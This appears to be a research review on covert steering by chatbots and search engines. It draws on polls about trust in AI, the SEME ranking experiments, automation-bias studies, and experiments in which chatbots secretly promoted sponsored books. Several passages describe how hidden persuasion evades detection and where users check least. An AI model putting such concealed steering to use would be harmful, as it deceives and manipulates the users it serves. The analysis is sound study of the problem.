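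Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Republicans saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. On average, the perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, respondents rated Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the most left-leaning. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall considers this surprising given Musk's dislike of "woke" AI. Few people would suspect Musk of wanting a left-wing chatbot, so this slant was probably unintended. Perceived slant also doesn't show how far the models actually lean, which auditors measure in other ways.

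The study gives some reason to doubt the concealment claim, because participants noticed slant. But unlike most users at home, they had a second answer to compare and a researcher telling them what to look for. Most Americans also know roughly what left-wing and right-wing arguments sound like. Participants saw an Alibaba model's answer as left-leaning when it called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Few people could as easily notice that an answer about vacuum cleaners had left out an argument.

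When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less biased and trusted them more. These answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted. A deployer therefore has a commercial reason to make its adviser sound impartial, and can do so through the system prompt. A reputation for balance on politics could also help a deployer hide its steering on a less familiar subject.

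### Why both findings can be true

Much of the distrust comes from people who don't use AI. In NORC's poll, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, as did 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users, and 20% of those who never used it. Trust among all users, weighted by the size of the three user groups, was about 68%, compared with 50% for the full sample. The Reuters Institute found a similar gap for news, with 44% of chatbot users trusting what chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users. The worldwide average is only 20% because non-users vastly outnumber users.

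A chatbot can steer only the people who consult it, so users' views matter more here than the public's. How many people that is, for political information, depends on the question:

| Question | Who and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Do you use chatbots to get news? | US adults, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 13% |
| Are you likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates? | US registered voters, May 2026 (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*) | 15% |
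| Do you ask ChatGPT about politics? | Americans, estimate from a 2025 survey (*AI's Political Architecture*) | about 20% |
| Do you use chatbots for news weekly? | International survey, 2026 (Reuters Institute) | 10% |

Only 7% of US adults rely on AI for news a great deal or a fair amount, according to May 2026 Gallup figures reported in Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). But people who avoid chatbots may still get an AI's account of an issue from a search engine, since 60% of US adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries above search results.

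People may also rate AI poorly on its own and still prefer it to the alternative. Many of CNTI's interviewees thought the news media were biased, sensational or commercially motivated, and chatbots looked good by comparison. In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. None of these polls compares AI with a shop assistant or a paid reviewer, the comparison that matters most for the vacuum cleaner example.

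Answers are also likely to vary by topic. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), optimists about AI's effects outnumber pessimists for health care, science and search engines, but pessimists outnumber optimists for news media, government and politicians. These questions concern how AI will change people's dealings with each sector, so they are only a rough guide to perceived impartiality. Still, people are probably at their most suspicious when polled about political information. According to Pew, 20 per cent of US adults use chatbots for medical advice, and they may not be as suspicious of the answers they get there.

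Finally, when a pollster asks about "AI", people may think of everything they have heard about it, including fake videos. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 70% were worried about AI-generated deepfakes in the 2026 election. Someone who asks an AI a question, by contrast, sees a single answer, usually fluent and friendly and often with links. CNTI's interviewees tended to treat links as a sign of accuracy and seldom opened them. One said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

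### Trust, reliance and influence

Sceptical people often rely on AI anyway. One of CNTI's Indian interviewees had lost money by following a chatbot's financial advice and was wary of its forecasts, but still asked for them. Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information at least once, and none had given up chatbots because of it. They mostly checked answers when the stakes were high or the answer contradicted what they already thought. Steering that matches a user's existing opinion would therefore often go unchecked, even if the user would tell a pollster that AI is untrustworthy.

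People who trust AI more do not always check it less. Washington AI Network reports that 34% of daily users always check AI answers against another source, compared with 15% of Americans overall. The overall figure may be lower partly because it includes people with no AI answers to check. Both figures are self-reported, and some people will claim to be more careful than they are.

A survey can't establish that seeing a chatbot as impartial makes people more likely to follow its advice. At best, it could show that people who consider chatbots impartial follow more of their advice. That could be because useful advice had earned their trust, or because some people are easily persuaded and trust everyone. Cheng and colleagues assigned a flattering chatbot at random and found that it raised trust, which shows that a chatbot's answers can affect how much people trust it. To test whether trust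 also makes people easier to persuade, researchers have to change what people believe about the source and then measure persuasion, as Lu, Tormala and Duhachek have done.

Surveys are even less help with the concealment claim, because people who don't notice the steering can't report it. They could measure how common perceived impartiality is by asking users, straight after an answer, whether anyone stood to gain from their choice. The closest question in these polls is a hypothetical one about advertising. Across 32 countries, 46% of people told Ipsos in 2026 that they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers, which gives a deployer that sells such influence good reason not to disclose it.

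## Experiments on biased search rankings

Researchers tested covert steering on search engines well before chatbots became common. Like a chatbot, a search engine doesn't show how it chose its answer, and many of its users have considered it neutral. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2012 Pew survey in which 66% of search engine users called search engines "a fair and unbiased source of information". Few of the AI polls measured perceived impartiality this directly.

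The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) is the shift in people's preferences caused by biased search rankings. The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson described it in a 2015 paper on five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Epstein (2023) reprints the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

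### The same pages in a different order

The first three experiments each used 102 people from the San Diego area. The choice was between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, because few Americans would already have a favourite. Participants read short biographies, rated both candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to look for more information on Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real search results spread over five pages, before voting again.

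All participants could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, a second group saw the reverse, and a third saw an order that favoured neither.

In the second and third experiments, Epstein and Robertson also tried to mask the bias by including one result that favoured the other candidate among the six on the opening page. They first swapped the fourth result with the 27th, then placed the opposing result higher by swapping the third with the 28th. The other five results on the page still favoured the same candidate.

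The fourth experiment repeated the bolder version online with 2,100 Americans. For the fifth, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 general election. Each voter saw results that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, with no neutral group.

### What "20% or more" means

Epstein and Robertson report their results as "vote manipulation power" (VMP). They count the people who support the candidate favoured by their own search results, before the search ($x$) and after it ($x'$), and calculate

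$$\text{VMP} = \frac{x' - x}{x}.$$

In the first experiment, each group had 34 people. Support for Gillard in the pro-Gillard group rose from 8 to 22, and support for Abbott in the pro-Abbott group rose from 23 to 24. Total support for the favoured candidates therefore rose from 31 to 46, giving a VMP of 15/31, or 48%. That increase equals 22% of the 68 people who saw a biased order. The VMP is about twice as large because its denominator is the number of people who initially supported the favoured candidate, usually about half of the group in a two-person race.

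| Experiment | VMP | Net shift, as a share of everyone who saw a biased order | Share who showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 48.4% | 22% | 25% |
| San Diego, opposing result in fourth place | 63.3% | 28% | 15% |
| San Diego, opposing result in third place | 36.7% | 16% | 0% |
| US online, opposing result in third place | 37.1% | 19% | 8.6% |
| India, 2014 election | 10.6% | 4% | 0.5% |

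The paper's main finding is that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by "20% or more". Suppose that 800 of an electorate's 1,000 voters use the internet, and that 80 of those 800 are undecided, with 40 leaning toward each candidate. A VMP of 20% would increase the favored candidate's share of this group from 40 to 48, moving 8 people, or 0.8% of the electorate. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 16 votes, or 1.6 percentage points. That could decide a close election, but it is much smaller than a 20-point change.

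In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that the VMP adds together the effects of helping each candidate, although a real manipulator would help only one. She also disputes Epstein and Robertson's description of it as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. She is right about the description, since only 8 of the 80 undecided voters in the example changed their minds. But Epstein and Robertson's formula for the largest margin that a search company could overturn still works for two candidates if undecided voters are evenly split, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. The VMP is much harder to interpret with three candidates, and Zweig constructs a case in which it reaches 110%. She prefers to describe the Indian result as a shift of 2–4% of all voters, depending on the candidate.

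Zweig traces the 20% figure to the Indian experiment, where the VMP rises from 10.6% to 19.8% if Epstein and Robertson leave out 56 people who turned against the favoured candidate. They argue that a real search company could predict who would react this way and show those people something else. But leaving out only the people who moved in the wrong direction is bound to raise the VMP. Epstein also often cites 80%, a figure that comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. Zweig points out that researchers who check many small groups will find some extreme results by chance.

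In the US online experiment, 54% of people chose Gillard after seeing the neutral order, compared with 70% after the pro-Gillard order and 33% after the pro-Abbott order. Among these people, who knew almost nothing about either candidate, the biased orders moved the vote 16 points towards Gillard and 21 points towards Abbott.

### Did people notice?

Almost no participants were recorded as noticing the bias in the masked rankings, but Epstein and Robertson's method undercounted those who did. They asked whether anything about the search rankings had "bothered" participants, then looked for words such as "biased" in the written comments. They did not ask about bias directly because a leading question could have produced false reports, and they acknowledge that they probably missed some people who had noticed.

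The 2017 follow-up suggests that these measures missed many participants who noticed the bias, so an awareness rate of zero doesn't mean that nobody noticed. Some of the follow-up's participants saw a banner stating that their results were biased towards a named candidate, yet the same kind of measure counted only 21.5% of participants in that experiment as aware. The others may have ignored the banner, or read it and not been bothered.

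### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein and colleagues ran the follow-up with 3,600 people from 39 countries, 86% of them in the United States. The candidates this time were David Cameron and Ed Miliband, rivals in the 2015 British election. A third of the participants saw no warning, a third saw the banner, and a third saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

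| Warning | VMP | Net shift, as a share of everyone who saw a biased order | Share who showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 19% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11% | 21.5% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 6.5% | 23.4% |

People who saw the labels also spent more time on lower-ranked pages, so their views may have shifted less because they had read more of the other side rather than because they distrusted the search engine. The warnings were also unusually informative, since they identified the candidate who benefited. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of vaccination searches in which generic warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless they came with clear facts.

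Epstein and colleagues report that only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the effect completely. This is nearly true by definition, because an alternating list has no favoured candidate for people to shift towards. Of the 400 people who saw alternating results without a warning, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 switched away from him.

Without a warning, noticing the bias did not protect people. The VMP was 67.9% among those who showed awareness of the bias and 36.8% among the rest. With the banner, it was slightly lower among those who showed awareness (16.7% against 23.6%), and with the labels the two groups were about equal. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people who notice a bias without being warned treat it as an endorsement, reasoning that a candidate must be good if even the search results favour him.

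The way the VMP is calculated may explain part of the gap. People are probably quicker to notice bias against a candidate they already support, so fewer of those who notice it would have begun on the favoured side. Suppose 60 people notice the bias, 20 of them began on the favoured side, and 12 of the others switch to it. The VMP is 12/20, or 60%. If 30 had begun on the favoured side, the same 12 switches would give a VMP of 40%.

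The follow-up's authorship is also disputed. According to AIBRT, Epstein's research institute, he objects to the inclusion of two of the four authors and has asked the publisher to withdraw the article. His objection is about who did the work, not whether the data are sound.

### Independent tests

Other researchers have also found that search results can change opinions, but they disagree about how much the order matters. In *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014) compared ordinary Google with search engines that emphasised websites for or against vaccination. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, count this among the studies in which users tended to adopt the favoured view. But they point out that in all these studies, most results on the first page favoured one view. The order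 might have mattered only because it determined which pages people read.

To separate the two explanations, Draws and colleagues gave 364 people with mild opinions one page of ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist. Every page had five results in favour and five against, but the order ranged from well mixed to all of one side first. People changed their minds by similar amounts whatever the order, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by more than 8 to 1.

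This null result is weaker than it looks, because the main analysis measured the size of each change but not its direction. A biased order could push people one way without making their changes any larger. When Draws and colleagues compared direction, they found a gap of 0.67 points on a seven-point scale between people who saw all the supporting results first and people who saw all the opposing ones first. They had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive. Opinions also tended to follow the mix of pages that people had opened, which fits the idea that ranking affects opinions mainly by changing what people read.

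*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) supports this idea, since a ranking's bias helped predict changes of opinion only when participants clicked through to the articles. Bias can also put people off. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), people who saw biased results interacted less with the search page, and 19% of all participants abandoned the search, perhaps because the results provoked them. A chatbot doesn't depend on clicks, because it puts the chosen points in the answer itself.

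### Suggestions and single answers

In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018) later examined another part of the search page, the phrases a search engine suggests as someone types. Negative suggestions drew far more clicks than neutral or positive ones, and people were more likely to click on a negative suggestion that matched what they already believed. A search company could therefore help a candidate by removing negative suggestions about that candidate but keeping those about a rival.

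*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) examines search engines and voice assistants that give a single answer. In its first experiment, 421 people used a biased list of results, either with or without an answer box. The VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people with the box opened an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for those without it, so they had fewer opportunities to see the opposing view. Salvi and colleagues' book-shopping experiment includes both a search page and chatbots, which allows a more direct comparison of the two formats.

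Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, found that biased results also shifted opinions on non-political topics among people who had not made up their minds. This makes the search experiments more relevant to product advice, where users often start without a firm preference.

### From the laboratory to real elections

Critics have good reason to doubt that the effect would be as large in a real election, because the San Diego and US online participants had barely heard of the candidates. In the US online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew more. The Indian experiment partly answers this criticism, because voters in a real campaign who knew the candidates well still shifted their preferences, though by much less.

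Participants searched only once, for about five to ten minutes on average, and voted immediately afterwards. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect might be temporary, but they expect repeated exposure to strengthen it. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) reports that shifts grow when people see similarly biased content several times. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) examines exposure to several platforms with the same bias. Real voters also hear from the other side. Epstein and Robertson reply that a candidate cannot counteract the bias of a dominant search engine, but the candidate can still advertise and campaign elsewhere. In the 2017 follow-up, Epstein and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the influence of biased rankings.

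Epstein's claims about real elections go much further than the experiments. In an article for ProMarket, he writes that Google has probably been deciding the outcome of more than a quarter of the world's national elections. In his Senate testimony, he says Google shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. The 2015 paper had said only that biased rankings could conceivably affect many elections, because nearly a quarter of national elections are won by less than 3%.

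To show that a search company swung an election, researchers would need evidence that its results were biased at the time and that the bias changed how people voted. To call it covert steering, they would also need evidence that the company did so deliberately. Epstein's team records search results from volunteers' computers and reports political bias in them. Even if those reports are accurate, the recorded results can't show how anyone voted. The 2015 paper also acknowledges that a company could attribute such bias to the normal working of its algorithm.

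In a response quoted in Communications of the ACM, Google says that it makes no ranking changes specific to elections or candidates and that such changes would undermine trust in its results. Regulators have taken action against Google for favouring its own shopping service, but that does not show that it has favoured a candidate.

### Position or trust?

The search experiments show that a tool people commonly trust can influence them without most of them reporting anything wrong. They don't show that perceived impartiality made the influence stronger. All but the Indian experiment compared biased results with neutral ones, which covers both rows of the four-cell table. But Epstein and Robertson did not lead some participants to believe that Kadoodle was impartial and others that its owner had an interest in the election. Without that comparison, the experiments can't test the concealment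 claim either.

Epstein and Robertson attribute the effect largely to trust, because people expect search companies to put the best results first. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) notes that earlier studies linking rank to clicks had not directly tested this explanation. Position can matter without that trust. Epstein and Robertson cite an experiment in which being listed first on a ballot increased a candidate's votes by 15%, although few voters would take ballot order as advice. Similarly, a user who suspects a search engine of bias but reads only the first page will still see mostly one side.

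People also don't accept a search result just because it appears at the top. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* varied the position of a false result about Covid-19 vaccines for children, and participants distrusted it even when it came first.

Epstein and Robertson (2016), in *Why Is the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) So Large?*, report an experiment in which 44.2% of a high-trust group shifted towards the candidate favoured by the rankings, compared with 17.1% of a low-trust group. The low-trust group's shift was not statistically significant. The experiment tested the idea that everyday searches train people to rely on the top results. On this account, most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is usually right. People then carry the habit of relying on it over to questions that have no single correct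 answer.

This is the best evidence from search that trust increases a biased tool's influence, but it concerns trust in the accuracy of high-ranked results, not in the impartiality of the search engine's owner. Someone can rely on a search engine for the capital of Kentucky and still suspect its owner of favouring a candidate.

The warnings in the 2017 follow-up come closer to the payoff claim, because people shifted less when told that the results were slanted. But the warnings described the list without suggesting that anyone had slanted it for gain. People with neutral results saw a notice that their page did not appear biased, so the groups differed in what they were told as well as in the ranking they saw.

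## Experiments on deference to automated advice

A search engine leaves people to choose what they read, but an automated adviser gives them an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an answer without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice despite contradictory information, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Covert steering could exploit both kinds of error. The vacuum cleaner buyer might choose model A because the chatbot recommends it, and never learn that A is noisy because the chatbot leaves this out.

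### Deferring to an aid known to be fallible

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Linda Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

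The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underrated the aid, estimating that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They probably followed it because checking took attention that they needed for the joystick. Following it worked fairly well, as they handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the students without the aid. Their reliance on an aid they underrated casts some doubt on the payoff claim, which assumes that people's beliefs about an adviser affect how far they follow it. If people follow advice mainly to save effort, a suspicious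 user may be almost as easy to steer as a trusting one.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the early research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and also gave attention a central role. They found automation bias in novices and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

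### Professionals who received wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether physicians would catch errors that researchers had planted in an LLM's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

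Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The second group's leading diagnosis was also right less often, by 18 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of that group's cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger.

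Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped, only that it did not prevent the loss. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may be due to the second group missing out on good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

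Experience offers some protection against wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that actually came from the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The design resembles the strategy of Sobel's hostile adviser, who builds trust before exploiting it.

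Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, puts automation bias at 7%. The pathologists first judged alone whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, and in 29 they did the reverse. But the 560 include every case in which the AI was right or agreed with the pathologist, so the rate among cases where it could have misled them must be higher. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong judgement more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

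In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed an AI's wrong advice about identifying aircraft in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The gap between the groups does not show that training protected the cadets, because they may differ from the public in many other ways.

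The task also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Many of those nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Of the studies in which experts did tasks from their own jobs, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are susceptible still holds, given the mammogram results, but the size of the effect among online workers is a poor guide to how a radiologist behaves at work. It may be a better guide to the behavior of a hurried shopper who knows little about the vacuum cleaners they are comparing.

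How the adviser presents its answer can matter as much as who reads it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases. Some worked alone and others saw advice from GPT-4, including its mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. When GPT-4 was wrong, about 30% of their diagnoses matched its answer. Other radiologists saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and when the top one was wrong, 63% to 80% of their diagnoses matched it.

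There is only weak evidence that a deployer can steer users more effectively by putting its product at the top of a list of alternatives than by recommending it alone, although a list looks more balanced. GPT-4's top answer was wrong in seven cases in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, so the radiologists who saw lists may simply have received more misleading advice. Some would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis without it.

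### Learning a machine's bias

In all these studies, people gave a wrong answer after seeing one. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) examined whether people also absorb a machine's bias and apply it to judgements they make before seeing its answer. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

Glickman and Sharot began by showing 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second at a time. Participants judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. Because the human answers were inconsistent, the network could predict them more accurately by giving the more common answer more often.

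A new group of 50 people then did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer to the same set and could then change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Their first answers also drifted toward "more sad", although they gave these before seeing the AI's answer to that set. Over the 300 trials, 56.3% of first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4% in the last.

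If steered advice has the same effect, a user who has often asked a chatbot about products could favour the ones it recommended even when shopping without it. Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long the effect lasts.

They repeated the experiment with the labels swapped, using three groups of 50 people. One group saw the AI's answers but believed they came from another participant, another saw human answers but believed they came from an AI, and the third saw human answers labelled as human. The table shows how often people changed their answer after a disagreement, and how far their first answers moved towards "more sad" compared with when they worked alone.

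| Source of the answers | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Changed 33%; moved 6.4 points | Changed 17%; moved 3.9 points |
| Human | Changed 32%; moved 2.5 points | Changed 11%; moved 0.9 points |

The same AI moved people less when they thought it was a person. By the last block, 55.3% of their first answers were "more sad", compared with 61.4% for those who knew it was an AI. The label most clearly affected whether people changed an answer immediately. It also significantly affected how the bias in first answers grew over time, but not the average size of that bias.

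This is close to the four-cell experiment needed to test the payoff claim. The AI's answers were strongly biased, and the human answers were mildly biased, since they also leaned slightly towards "more sad". Under the AI label, the AI's answers moved people 3.9 points further than the human answers did, compared with 3.0 points under the human label. This 0.9-point gap is in the direction the payoff claim predicts, but it is small and was not statistically significant. The AI label seems to have made people more receptive to the answers whether or not they were strongly biased.

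The label also did not isolate perceived impartiality. Glickman and Sharot suggest that people may have thought the AI was better at the task. Participants had no reason to think that an AI or another participant would profit from their seeing more sad faces.

### What people said about the influence

Glickman and Sharot asked about influence in a different experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. Each person worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always accurate, one overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and one made equally large errors but in both directions.

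Working with the biased algorithm shifted people's own estimates about 2 points to the right. The shift averaged 5 points among another 50 people who worked only with that algorithm, and for longer. The erratic algorithm caused no significant shift, which suggests that people absorb errors that consistently point one way, as those produced by covert steering do, but not errors that cancel out.

Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculated that the two had influenced them equally, with the accurate algorithm making them more accurate and the biased one making them more biased. Participants reported about as much influence from the biased algorithm as from the erratic one. They may have realised that both gave poor answers, but not that the biased one had shifted their judgement.

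This result supports part of the concealment claim because it shows that people can underestimate an influence on them. But participants did not say whether they thought the algorithm was biased or whether somebody had designed it to be, and no group was warned of a hidden interest. The experiment therefore cannot show whether perceived impartiality made the influence harder to notice.

Glickman and Sharot also found the effect with a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man from a line-up of six people as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

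### When people prefer algorithms and when they avoid them

The AI label made people more willing to change their answers about faces, but it does not always have that effect. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This was true for estimates about an image and forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

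The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) point out that people often choose a human's forecasts over an algorithm's even though the algorithm is more accurate. They are especially likely to do this after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes this to an expectation that machines should be perfect, so people see a machine's error as proof of a basic fault but more readily excuse a human's error as the result of circumstances.

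*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies covering 82,078 participants. People had a modest preference for AI, of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for the answer to be tailored to an individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and estimating when an artist made a painting as examples of tasks where people preferred AI.

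Aversion to AI may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years and was smaller in more realistic studies.

These findings suggest that labeling advice as AI-generated would help a deployer more when the advice compares suction and noise than when it concerns a marriage. But many of the experiments predate current chatbots, which can tailor an answer to everything a user has told them. Preferring human advice also does little to protect someone who has only a chatbot to ask.

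Capability and personalisation are different from impartiality. A person might prefer an AI's sales forecast because the AI can process more data or because it has no sales target to meet. A study that changes only the forecast's label cannot separate these reasons.

### From accidental error to motive

People may see an automated adviser as less biased when they believe it is more accurate. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, showed 1,072 Americans a false claim about gun ownership and crime, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. They told some participants that the fact-checker was 97% accurate and others that it was 67% accurate. Everyone also read that a non-partisan group had funded it, so that the developers' apparent interest was the same for both groups. Participants who read the higher figure believed the false claim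 less and rated the fact-checker as less biased.

A deployer could therefore make its adviser seem more impartial just by advertising its accuracy. The result is another reason for experiments on the payoff claim to measure both beliefs.

The physicians, radiologists and students in these experiments had reason to think that their adviser might be mistaken, but not that anyone wanted them to choose wrongly. Their reluctance to put effort into checking should matter just as much when the bias is deliberate, because people who do not check advice will miss its errors, whatever the cause. The gradual drift in people's own judgements also depended on the direction of the AI's answers, and nothing in Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggests that the drift would be weaker if someone had chosen that direction.

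The protection that experience gives may not extend to steered advice. A radiologist can check a suggestion against the mammogram and find that it is wrong. When steered advice is accurate but selective, only someone who already knew the market would notice which facts were missing. People's tendency to distrust automated advice after seeing it make a mistake would also help little, because a buyer who is reasonably happy with model A never sees a mistake.

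Knowing about a motive is also more useful than knowing that an adviser is fallible. Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail but not when, so they could only be sure of catching its errors by checking every instruction. A user who knows that the maker of model A pays the deployer can check only the recommendations of A. These experiments therefore can't show how much a user would gain from learning about the payment.

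A model's accidental errors may fall on questions where the user would catch them, as some of GPT-4's did with the radiologists, but a deployer can limit deliberate steering to subjects that its users know little about and rarely check.

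## Experiments in which a chatbot was secretly slanted

Several research teams have built chatbots to favour a product or policy and let people use them without disclosing this. Their experiments measure how far people follow the chatbot and how many notice the slant.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi and colleagues ran their book-shopping experiment in January and February 2026 with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles and expected to receive it. The shop's software marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest on average. Shoppers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

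Participants used one of five versions of the shop. Four had a chatbot, which ran on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The choice of model made no significant difference.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
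| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only the version with labels told participants about the promotion, so the other four are all examples of covert steering.

Salvi and colleagues measured detection accuracy by asking participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the shop had favoured. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and people who reported no bias score zero. Average detection accuracy therefore depends on both how many people reported bias and how accurately they identified the sponsored books. With the undisguised persuading chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

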